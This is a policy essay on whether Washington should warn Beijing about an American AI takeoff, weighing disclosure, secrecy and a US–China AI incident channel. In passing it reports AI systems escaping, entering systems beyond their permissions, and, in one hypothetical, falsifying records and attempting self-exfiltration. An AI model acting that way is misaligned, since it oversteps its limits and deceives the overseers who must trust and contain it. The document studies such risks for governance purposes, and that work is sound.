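Kokotajlo's more recent proposal gives China a much larger part. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which his group published in July 2026, describes a verified agreement between the United States and China to ban runaway takeoffs and delay superintelligence until about 2040. Developers would publish how they train their most advanced models, while customers' use of AI would stay private. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), 80,000 Hours' summary of an interview with him, his group gives the plan or something like it a 5% to 20% chance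 of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

### Showing restraint

News of a takeoff would leave Chinese leaders wondering what the United States meant to do with it. Patell and Guest examine how Washington could reassure them. The worst fear is "trampling", their term for the United States using a decisive advantage to destroy another state's independence. Restraint, as they define it, is a strategy of showing that the United States would not do this even if its AI made it easy. They doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, but China might attack because it believed in one. They argue that restraint is in America's own interest because it gives up only the ability to trample others and makes a ruinous war less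 likely.

The promise would be hard to make believable. A penalty that would hurt the United States today might be trivial once AI had made the country far richer and stronger. Its leaders might also be replaced, or change their minds when they saw what AI let them do.

Patell and Guest test several kinds of costly signal, an act that a sender with hostile intentions would be unwilling to perform. Spending money now to show good faith doesn't work, because an aggressive government would do it too, since it gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack. A public pledge works better, because a government loses something by breaking it. In their basic model, *V* is what an aggressive United States would gain by trampling China, and *m* is what it would lose by breaking its word. The pledge prevents both trampling and war only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. The loss of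 reputation alone is unlikely to be that large, so Patell and Guest look for measures that would increase *m*.

| Measure | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Officials repeat assurances and learn whether China believes them | Private assurances cost nothing to give |
| Model specifications | Developers write respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules for their AI's behaviour | AI systems do not follow such rules reliably |
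| Hardware limits | Chips block the most threatening capabilities | The technology may take years, and general research could still produce weapons |
| Personnel | The president appoints people with a record of restraint | Power may change them |
| Rules for government use | Agencies audit their AI and limit access to versions without safeguards | The rules add little to the cost of breaking a promise |
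| Secret weapons programmes | The Pentagon tells more of Congress about weapons derived from AI | China may infer that such weapons are coming |
| War powers | The president must consult Congress before a first strike | A fast automated strike could fall outside the legal definitions |
| Escrow | A third country holds American chips and can seize or destroy them | The United States might take them back by force |
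| Active shields | Weapons can fire only after an enemy attack | Either side might fool the sensors |
| Automatic degradation | A detected first strike disables key American assets | A false alarm could trigger it |

Patell and Guest call the last three measures speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today. They expect no single measure to be enough but hope that several together might be. Even the full package would probably not reassure China completely if it were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it.

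They are more hopeful if China is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on track to get one, or whether Washington would use it to trample China. Restraint then only has to keep China from becoming fearful enough to attack.

Disclosure removes some of that helpful doubt. Suppose Beijing puts the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at one in two, the chance that the United States is on track for one at one in five, and the chance that Washington would use it against China at one in two. Beijing would then see a 5% risk of such an advantage being used against it. If news of the takeoff raises the second estimate to four in five, the risk becomes 20%. American promises would have to cut the third estimate to one in eight to bring the risk back to 5%. Patell and Guest's argument therefore supports disclosure with commitments much more strongly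 than a bare warning. It also supports adopting measures of restraint before there is anything to disclose, although they caution that some measures, such as a revised Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, could themselves suggest that Washington knows of new capabilities.

### Whom to tell

A private message to China alone is fast, and it lets both leaders think before they have to respond in public. In 1944, Niels Bohr similarly urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before it was finished. But a private message is less credible. Patell and Guest call private assurances a standard example of cheap talk, a message that its sender gives up nothing to send and so may send whether or not it is true. Allies would also be a problem. If Japan learned that Washington had told Beijing first, it might well wonder what else the two had settled.

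William MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a plan that includes both allies and China. The United States would commit in advance to pause its most advanced AI development for a month once a panel of experts declared that a takeoff had begun. During that month it would host talks on treaties for AI and the weapons AI might make possible. China and European countries could attend if they verifiably paused too and did not steal models. MacAskill wants the panel to act early, while other states can still put pressure on the leader, for instance by withholding essential equipment. That pressure from allies would give an agreement some force that a private understanding lacks. But including more governments would lead to more leaks, and he concedes that the plan needs an American lead of well over a month and a takeoff that lasts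 months rather than weeks. He presents the plan as unfinished work that he does not intend to pursue.

Announcing a breakthrough to the public brings in the outside scrutiny that Kokotajlo wants. It also gives leaders more to lose by breaking their promises, though Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking faith with a rival. But an announcement also informs every other AI company. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Public warnings are also easy to dismiss. After Anthropic announced the dangers of Mythos, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

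In the hypothetical case, these considerations favour testing the system briefly, then telling Beijing privately, then making a public announcement. An envoy would tell the Chinese leadership that an American system now does most of one company's AI research, that Washington is still checking how far this will go, and that it will not use the system against China's nuclear forces. The envoy would also propose that experts from both countries meet at once. Washington would tell its allies within days, before the public. Keeping the message secret for months would lose most of the benefits advocates hope for, since nobody else could examine the system or hold Washington to its promises.

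### Whether disclosure hands China a target

The most obvious objection is that the message reveals to China what to attack. Katzke and Futerman answer that a project of this kind needs enormous data centres, which rivals can already see from space. The envoy also does not need to name the company, the site or the method.

This answers only part of the objection. China may know where all the large American data centres are without knowing which of them matters, and its spies and hackers would learn from even a vague message that the search was worth the effort. But they are presumably searching already, and if China finds the system by itself, it gets the location without any of the promises.

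A related argument is that some visibility makes the situation safer. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a world in which each country holds back for fear that others would sabotage its AI projects, an arrangement known as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They think it is stable only if countries can see a good deal of one another's projects. A government that cannot see has to guess, and may act on its worst guess. But the arrangement also requires each side to be able to damage what it sees, which offers little reassurance to a company whose data centre could be a target. Leaving the data centre's address out of the message gives it some protection, but the message still gives China a new reason to strike, and to do so soon.

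## The case for keeping the breakthrough secret

A Chinese government that doesn't know about the takeoff will presumably carry on as before, but a warning might give it a new reason to strike. This argument for silence doesn't depend on thinking badly of Beijing. Silence would also protect the American lead, avoid telling spies what to look for, and give Washington time to check whether the takeoff is real.

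### What silence would protect

The US lead over China in AI may be short. David Sacks, the former White House AI "czar", put it at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The same article cites Stanford's AI Index as suggesting that Chinese models had largely erased the lead. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites expert estimates of seven to ten months.

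These estimates cover only released models. In early 2026, companies' internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones, according to *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration. Adding those two months to Sacks's estimate gives a lead of eight to eleven months, or less if Chinese companies hold models back too.

A lead of a few weeks matters more during a takeoff than in an ordinary year, because the AI gets more done each week. A Chinese laboratory that heard about the breakthrough could redirect its staff and chips at once, even without knowing how the system worked. OpenAI, for example, started its effort on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing only rumours.

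The government also needs time to be sure the company is right. If Washington reported a takeoff that then stalled, it would have alarmed China for nothing, and China might ignore the next warning.

### When states reveal their military secrets

Governments have long faced a similar choice with weapons. Some capabilities, unlike a new tank, may stop working once the enemy learns about them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these clandestine capabilities. In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret because the Soviets could respond by making their submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told Moscow, and the United States took years to recover some of the tracking ability it had lost.

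A government that keeps a weapon secret cannot use it to deter an enemy. It can announce the weapon without demonstrating it, but the enemy may not believe the claim. A demonstration is more convincing but also helps the enemy work out a defence.

Most scholars had concluded that states gain little by revealing clandestine capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that a state in a long peacetime rivalry can benefit from revealing one if the rival is unlikely to find a good countermeasure and the state has another way to achieve the same effect in case the rival does.

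Their earlier article gives an example at each extreme. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a programme in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command systems. Washington kept it secret because it had no similar capability in reserve and the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. Releasing it was less risky because the United States had other ways to listen and the Soviet air defence forces were too rigid to change their procedures quickly.

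Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), lists five things to consider before revealing a capability:

- how much the rival thinks it would change the military balance
- how the rival's bureaucracy would react
- how quickly the rival could counter it
- how much effort that would take
- how soon the state that reveals it could field something better

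*Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen et al., 2024), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses a mathematical model of a crisis between two great powers to identify three situations in which revealing a secret capability makes sense. A much stronger state can show its strength instead of using force against a rival that underestimates it. A state facing an equally strong but reckless rival can make the rival reconsider. A state whose weapons have performed badly in another war can repair its reputation. In all three, revealing the capability works by correcting the rival's low estimate of the state's power.

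### Applying the theory to a takeoff

In the hypothetical case, news of the takeoff would deter little, because China isn't about to attack anyone and a system that is good at AI research is not yet a weapon. Even if China were preparing to blockade Taiwan, its leaders would mainly conclude from the news that the United States would be stronger next year, which would give them little reason to wait.

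The United States could more easily replace what it might lose by warning China if other American companies were close to the same breakthrough. If none of them is close, a Chinese countermeasure or theft could eliminate the country's only lead, which is a reason for secrecy under Green and Long's first condition. Washington has less to lose from a warning if two competitors are a few weeks behind.

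China's ability to respond depends mostly on the company's security. A finished model is a file, and anyone who copies it has the system. Stealing it would be far cheaper than making a fleet of submarines quieter. Without the file or the methods behind it, China would have to repeat the research with its own chips and staff, which could take many months. The theory therefore suggests that the United States should secure the system before it considers telling anyone.

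Mahnken's last consideration favours telling China at some point. A state that can quickly field something better loses little by revealing what it has now, and a company in a takeoff improves its system every month. By the time China had countered the version it heard about, that version would be obsolete. But this holds only once the takeoff is well established, so it is a reason for waiting until then to tell China.

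The theory also leaves out the possibility that a technology could escape its owner's control, since Green, Long and Mahnken were writing about submarines and stealth bombers. They count a rival's effective response as a loss, but if the American AI system escaped control, Washington would want China to respond effectively.

The president could also tell China some things about a breakthrough and keep the rest secret. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, points out that a navy can reveal that it can hit ships at a certain range while hiding how the missile works. The United States did something similar with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. The Soviets knew the aircraft were being developed, but the Pentagon apparently fed them false technical details, and in 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting stealth aircraft.

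An AI company could likewise keep its methods secret after Washington disclosed the takeoff. But the disclosure alone would help a rival more than the disclosure of stealth did, because it would show Chinese laboratories that automating AI research works and is worth a much larger effort.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a guarded American lead in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicts that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, or perhaps only months in a fast takeoff.

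He also wants the lead for safety reasons. A country two years ahead could pause for six months in the middle of a takeoff to make sure it controlled its system. He expects that a country only two months ahead would race on instead and hope for the best. A six-month pause would use up most or all of the lead Sacks described.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads and would have gained little by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI gave a country a decisive advantage, either side could gain that advantage by secretly breaking an agreement, and each would expect the other to try.

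Aschenbrenner does want a deal with China eventually. He thinks that once it is clear the United States will win, it should promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. He reasons that China would agree because it could no longer win, and that the offer might prevent a last-ditch attack. MacAskill and Moorhouse, by contrast, want such a bargain before either country knows who will win.

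He himself expects a limited period before the leader can no longer be caught, during which rivals will have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres. Waiting is dangerous because he would make his offer only at the end of that period. The plan works only if China fails to notice how far ahead the United States is, or notices and does nothing, until it is too late to act.

Much of his case concerns security. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he writes that the scenario that worries him most is the theft of an automated AI researcher just as a takeoff begins. China could immediately use the stolen model to start its own takeoff, and the United States would lose its lead. He also worries about the theft of research methods, some of which a person could explain in an hour-long phone call.

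Preventing this would take data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, and staff who accept strict vetting and constant monitoring. Aschenbrenner thinks only the government can provide such protection. In *The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the government will be running the AI effort in some form, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site.

His one consolation is probably the best argument for silence. In 2024 he thought that Chinese leaders did not yet grasp how important the technology would be, and so had not ordered the most extreme espionage against American laboratories. Security therefore only had to improve faster than China's spying. He doesn't discuss a warning, but a message from the American president would probably make the company China's top espionage target overnight, before its defences were ready.

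The premise that Chinese leaders were overlooking AI was weaker by late 2026, when Beijing was negotiating with Washington over models that escape human control. But those leaders could take AI seriously in general without knowing that a particular company warranted their spies' full attention that month.

### What the lead-first camp argues now

In 2026, people with similar views write more about keeping technology from China than about hiding a breakthrough. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China wants agreements on AI because it is behind and intends to cheat. They expect American courts and institutions to hold the United States to its promises, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China complied. They want the United States to cut China off from chips and other inputs without its consent,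 and to go as fast as possible.

Dodge and Hochberg oppose agreements and do not argue for secrecy as such. But if China would use any talks to slow the leader down, a warning would invite such talks. They would presumably expect Beijing to respond to news of a takeoff by proposing a joint pause, and then to use the pause to catch up.

Others base the case for secrecy on cybersecurity. A former National Security Council official wrote in *China's own Mythos is coming*, a Financial Times article, that the security of America and its allies depends on maximising the lead over China. The America First Policy Institute wants companies to tell the US government about their best models as soon as they have them, including models they never plan to release, but wants those models kept secret from Beijing.

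The administration is fairly secretive. It discussed its framework for testing new models with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish the details, according to Semafor. Still, it has not built anything like the security project that Aschenbrenner expected. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that scores the predictions in his essays, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls went against the security response he forecast. The chip restrictions of November 2026 moved policy some way back towards that response.

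### How many people would know

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that thousands of people at the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, but perhaps a few dozen needed the details of any one breakthrough. He thinks a group that small could keep a secret. He points to trading firms, which protect strategies that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

AI companies show little sign of having become that strict. The America First Policy Institute says thousands of employees have access to new models before the government hears of them. By its count, over half of the researchers at the top companies are foreign nationals. Nationality alone is weak evidence that someone would spy, but a government trying to lock down a company quickly might exclude foreign researchers anyway. That would slow the research, and many people would realize that something had happened.

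It came close to doing so in June 2026. The Commerce Department barred foreigners, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using the company's two most powerful public models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models for everyone, so its customers learned of the problem at once. What appeared to be the text of the department's letter soon leaked, as did reports that a successor to Mythos had finished training late that month.

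These leaks revealed that a letter and a model existed, but not how to build the model. Stealth aircraft followed the same pattern, and the methods behind them stayed useful long after the programme's existence had leaked. According to Mahnken, the first press report of a small stealthy fighter appeared in 1975, and by 1983 the *New York Times* was describing the shape of a stealth bomber. The Air Force did not show either aircraft until November 1988. Engineers also sold or tried to sell secrets about the bomber to Moscow, yet in 1985 US intelligence still expected stealth aircraft to get past Soviet air defences for at least another decade.

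### Whether China already has a spy inside

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. If so, silence would hide the breakthrough from allies and the public but not from Chinese intelligence. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who made a similar claim but called it an assumption.

Aschenbrenner describes a documented case that is more modest but still worrying, in which a Google employee copied AI code into a note-taking app, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Google didn't notice at the time, and Aschenbrenner thinks the thief was caught only because of later carelessness, such as starting companies in China. A determined intelligence service would be more careful. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the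 research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a motivated state from stealing their models.

But a spy's report may not convince a country's leaders. Langan Riekhof and Lin recall that American analysts saw signs of a Communist build-up before the Tet Offensive of 1968 in Vietnam but did not expect a major attack during the holiday. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies failed to put together the fragments of intelligence each held. A Chinese agency could likewise have files from the American company without anyone in Beijing's leadership concluding that a takeoff had begun. By sending a warning, the president would settle the question for them. This is a real argument for silence even if the company has been hacked, though it relies on Chinese intelligence making a mistake and not correcting it.

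### What outsiders could see

AI companies already hold models back, so a company that stopped releasing new ones for two months would attract little attention. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. If the pause lasted six months, customers and investors would start asking questions, and the company could answer them only by lying, admitting that it was holding something back, or releasing a model that gave Beijing a good idea of its progress.

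A change in how companies use their computing power could be another sign. Aschenbrenner expects companies to run their automated researchers on the chips that normally serve customers, because those will outnumber the chips reserved for training. Customers might then face slower service or tighter limits, but a surge in demand could have the same effect. The America First Policy Institute proposes that companies report each month how much computing power they use for undisclosed models, which suggests that even the US government doesn't routinely get this figure.

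The security measures that best protect the system's design would draw attention to its existence. If a few hundred well-known researchers moved to a guarded site and stopped talking to their friends, Chinese analysts could guess why without stealing anything.

### Days or months

Silence for a few days, or even two or three weeks, is easy to defend. The company's leaders, a few dozen researchers and a small team of government testers could check the claim without moving anyone or withdrawing a product. The company could also use the time to tighten its security before China had a reason to probe its defenses.

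Silence for months is a different policy, because by then the government has finished checking and is waiting for its lead to grow. More people learn the secret each week, the next product is overdue, and rival companies begin to hear rumours. China may also find out in the way most likely to make it assume the worst. Aschenbrenner's plan doesn't strictly need months of silence. He assumes that China will eventually recognize AI's importance and compete, and he most wants to protect the model and the methods behind it. With enough government help, a company might protect those for many months after the news got out.

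Prolonged secrecy would also cause trouble inside the American government. Green and Long warn that when only a few officials know about a secret capability, the others make policy without knowing about it. If the White House had known of a takeoff in the autumn of 2026 and kept it from Treasury Secretary Bessent, he would have been offering China cooperation on AI safety without knowing the most important fact about the subject. If Bessent had known, every reassurance he gave Chinese officials about AI would have helped conceal the takeoff.

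## The case for warning only about accidents and shared dangers

A government can keep quiet about its progress in AI and still promise to report accidents. Under this middle position, Washington would tell Beijing if an American system malfunctioned dangerously, thieves stole a powerful model or a company lost control of one, and Beijing would do the same. Neither would reveal how fast its laboratories were progressing. Huxiu writes that an accident hotline would deal with accidents without interfering in the competition.

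This position is closest to current policy, since the channel agreed in September 2026 is for incidents. Bessent's original proposal covered only incidents serious enough to count as national security events, and he presented it as a means of communication, nothing like a treaty, according to Stanciuc. The position would also make Bessent's job more comfortable. If both governments have agreed to leave the race out of their talks, an American negotiator can decline to discuss it without deceiving anyone.

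### Why supporters ask for so little

Neither government has to give anything up to share information about common dangers. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), proposes that the two governments regularly exchange technical information without bargaining over it. Each would explain how it tests for a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. Neither would adopt a safety measure in exchange for a concession, and export controls would stay off the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 nuclear statement as a possible model, because each government wanted humans in control for its own reasons and the two negotiated only when and how to say so. This arrangement avoids Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties, that either side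 could win by cheating, because neither government would have promised to slow down. A government could still hide an accident.

The benefits are also roughly equal, at least in theory. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh work on China at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, they expect American officials to worry that China will demand something for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They argue that the best protection is for both governments to fear the same accidents about equally, so that neither can use its participation as leverage. They see signs of this shared fear in Washington's response to Mythos and in Xi's warnings about "technological loss of control". China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly,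 Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe making the American case about loss of control on a trip to China about two weeks before the May summit. They report finding enough common ground for structured talks.

Some Chinese experts also want warnings of this kind. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that governments that distrust each other may have little time to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack. A short message saying that a system is American and has malfunctioned could then prevent retaliation. The country that receives a warning may also be able to help. Xiao recalls that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain an OpenAI agent that had reportedly escaped during testing and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

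An accident line is also easier to defend in Washington than the bolder options. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* opposes enforceable limits on American AI but accepts crisis channels, because they would not constrain development. The think tank worries that broader talks could lead to such limits, since the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships in 1922, and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. The worry has some basis, since supporters of dialogue often hope that it will grow. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, for example, recommends a working group that starts with easy exchanges of information and moves on to real technical and political cooperation.

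### Proposals for a line and a dialogue

The idea predates the current talks. Three weeks after the Geneva meeting of May 2024, Ruhl (2024) proposed in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, published on Lawfare, that the two countries set up a dedicated AI hotline or agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing ones. Ruhl gives two examples. In one, an American military drone malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants China to know that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In the other, China learns that a company in a third country has built an advanced system that is gathering money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China calls the United States, and the two governments may have only minutes to act together.

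Ruhl would support the hotline with an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" that goes beyond accidents. It could require each country to announce major training runs (the computations that produce new models) and the deployment of new military AI. These announcements would give a rival some information about the race, but they might still miss the hypothetical case, because a takeoff could proceed through many small improvements without any single run large enough to announce.

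The IAPS proposal is narrower. Elmgren and Koh think that existing lines are too slow for AI incidents, lack technical experts and agreed procedures, and are too vulnerable to political quarrels, during which China has sometimes left calls unanswered. They set out seven principles for a new channel:

- Only the United States and China take part.
- The channel carries a narrow range of technical information, and officials use it routinely between emergencies.
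- Notices are voluntary, and the channel gives neither country an advantage.
- It deals with shared risks such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by groups other than states. Plainly hostile acts by either state go elsewhere.
- Both governments recognise it formally and keep funding it.
- Civilian agencies run it, since military contacts may be the first to suffer in a dispute.
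- The two governments can widen it later.

A three-tier framework would govern when and how officials use the channel. It builds on distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, draws between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. Following those distinctions, officials would routinely share information about newly discovered types of weakness, send a notice if a model were stolen, and respond jointly to an attack spreading through several countries. Elmgren and Koh prefer the word "notification" to "reporting", which sounds like a legal duty. They also rule out using the channel to assign blame or trade intelligence.

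They suggest the State Department for the American end, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with leading AI developers. The foreign ministry could handle the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator. Each pair would combine diplomats with people who understand the technology. They also mention putting the CAC in charge instead, which would bring in Chinese technical experts sooner.

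The governments have not followed this plan so far, since trade negotiators led the talks that produced the channel. Other hosts would have problems too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes overlapping mandates on both sides and finds that neither country has a mature system for governing the most advanced AI. A notice might therefore reach an office that cannot interpret it without consulting several others.

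A companion proposal from IAPS tries to deal with that problem before an emergency. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body with four functions:

1. agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
2. sharing information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own rules
3. setting procedures for notices
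4. consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, both civilian and military. Godek and Elmgren take the format from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss encounters at sea. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. The fourth function, review, may be the most useful in the long run because each government would learn how the other had understood its message.

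### The nuclear agreements behind these proposals

Ruhl's model is an agreement that Washington and Moscow signed on 30 September 1971 to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) requires each country to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of war. Each must also notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, and must announce planned missile launches that will leave its own territory in the other's direction. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either country may choose to inform the other or ask for information. Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline between the two governments.

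This agreement requires a country to give notice when it launches a missile towards the other, but not when it develops a better one. The launch rule applies even to a deliberate launch that goes to plan, because the other side could mistake it for an attack. The agreement therefore gives some support to people who want notices about more than accidents.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened the following April. The American one is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), they were never meant to manage crises, which was left to leaders and diplomats. They send routine notices in an agreed format, at first about missile launches and, under later treaties, also about inspections, military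 exercises and much else. Staff from the two centres meet at least once a year. Either government may also send other messages as a sign of goodwill, and all messages are confidential unless both agree otherwise. IAPS would also copy the American centre's staffing. That centre has a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy, and an AI centre could have a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI.

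In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Al-Sayed (2026) identifies a serious weakness in applying the nuclear model to AI. A government knows where its own missiles are, but companies hold the most advanced AI, and American companies share information with their government largely by choice. Some recent break-ins by AI models became known only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed considers a warning channel pointless unless governments also regulate the companies and hold them to account. Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped but don't want to wait for it to mature, since an AI emergency may come first. I think they are right not to wait, because a channel that misses some accidents is still better than none, provided nobody treats a lack of warnings as proof that nothing has gone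 wrong.

The third model comes from civilian nuclear power. Governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) in September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, which Moscow had acknowledged only after Sweden detected the fallout. The convention covers private companies as well as states. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state concerned must then notify affected countries "forthwith". It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, its cause if known, how it may develop, and what protective measures are planned, and then send updates. Every member must keep a contact point available at all hours.

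The words "likely to occur" are the important ones for AI, because they require a government to warn its neighbours before radiation reaches the border. But the convention applies only to accidents, so a country that builds a far more powerful reactor and runs it safely does not have to notify anyone.

### Whether a takeoff is an incident

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or compromised, creating a danger to people or property that requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude problems that develop slowly, such as a gradual decline in performance. Three variants of the hypothetical case can be tested against this definition.

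**Under control.** The system does most of the company's AI research, improves every month and stays within its limits. It is working as intended, and the takeoff happens over months rather than in a single event. Whether it endangers anyone in China depends on what the US government later does with it. An official who didn't warn China would therefore be following the rules.

Chinese leaders might see this variant as the most dangerous of the three. Huxiu reports that the two sides had not agreed on who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and that China did not want one side to set the threshold alone. If each government could decide what threatened it, Beijing would surely count an American takeoff as a threat. The IAPS definition avoids that dispute by leaving out shifts in power.

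Suppose government testers find that the system has falsified some of its experimental records and once tried to copy itself to an outside server, but the company blocked the attempt. This probably doesn't meet the definition. The behaviour is unexpected and the attempt is a discrete event, but nobody has been harmed, and the response may need only a few dozen engineers. An official who wanted to notify Beijing could still argue that the failed escape had endangered the public.

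A recent incident was just as hard to classify. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during internal training and evaluation, according to EconoTimes, and the company reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. This was a failure of control with no obvious danger to life or property, so a government that preferred silence could easily find a reason not to report something similar.

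If an AI system escapes and the company cannot shut down the copies running on servers in several countries, Washington should notify Beijing at once. The danger clearly justifies a warning, even before the copies do any damage.

The notice would be useful only if Chinese engineers could learn from it how capable the system was, how to recognise a copy and what the system had tried to do so far. Washington would then have to disclose the takeoff after all, in the middle of an emergency. If Washington instead described the system as an ordinary agent that had got loose, China might prepare for the wrong danger. Officials who had kept the secret for months might also spend the first hours arguing over how much to admit, and a delay of hours could determine whether anyone contained the system.

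Whether Washington should send a notice about a stolen model depends on who stole it. It should if the thief was a criminal group, because IAPS lists the theft of powerful models by non-state groups among the events the channel is for. Theft by Chinese spies would be a hostile act by a state and would fall outside the channel. But Washington might not know who was responsible, and if it was Chinese spies, a notice sent in good faith could reveal to Beijing that the United States had detected the theft.

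### A wider definition

One reply is to widen the definition so that the duty to notify begins before anyone is in danger. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and tests them on ten documented cases. Three kinds of event lead to immediate escalation, whether or not harm has followed: a system helps someone towards a weapon of mass destruction, someone steals a model, or a developer loses control of one. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report a single case of smallpox. A near miss that reveals a weakness in other systems leads to a lesser "alert".

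They contrast this with a California law that counts the theft of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death, injury or property damage. A developer can see that its model has been stolen but usually can't see what the thief does with it, so a rule that depends on harm may never apply.

The definitions give different answers for the hypothetical case mainly in its doubtful variant. The "likely to occur" column adapts the 1986 convention's radiation test to AI.

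| Variant | Elmgren and Koh | "Likely to occur" test | Gomez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under control | No notice | No notice | No notice |
| Doubtful, with a blocked escape | Probably no notice | Notice if a successful escape is likely | Probably an alert |
| Escaped | Notice | Notice | Immediate escalation |

Even the widest of these definitions leaves out a takeoff that stays under control. A threshold, another idea from Gomez and colleagues, might cover it. For continuous harms with no single event to report, such as the effect of chatbots on users' mental health, they suggest copying banks, which tolerate a certain level of fraud and escalate when losses exceed it. Two governments could set a similar threshold for the pace of AI research and notify each other when it was passed. But METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was so uncertain that officials could have argued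 about whether the company had crossed a threshold of double the earlier pace. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, add that a threshold works only if someone has the data needed to apply it, and for a secret system that would be the company.

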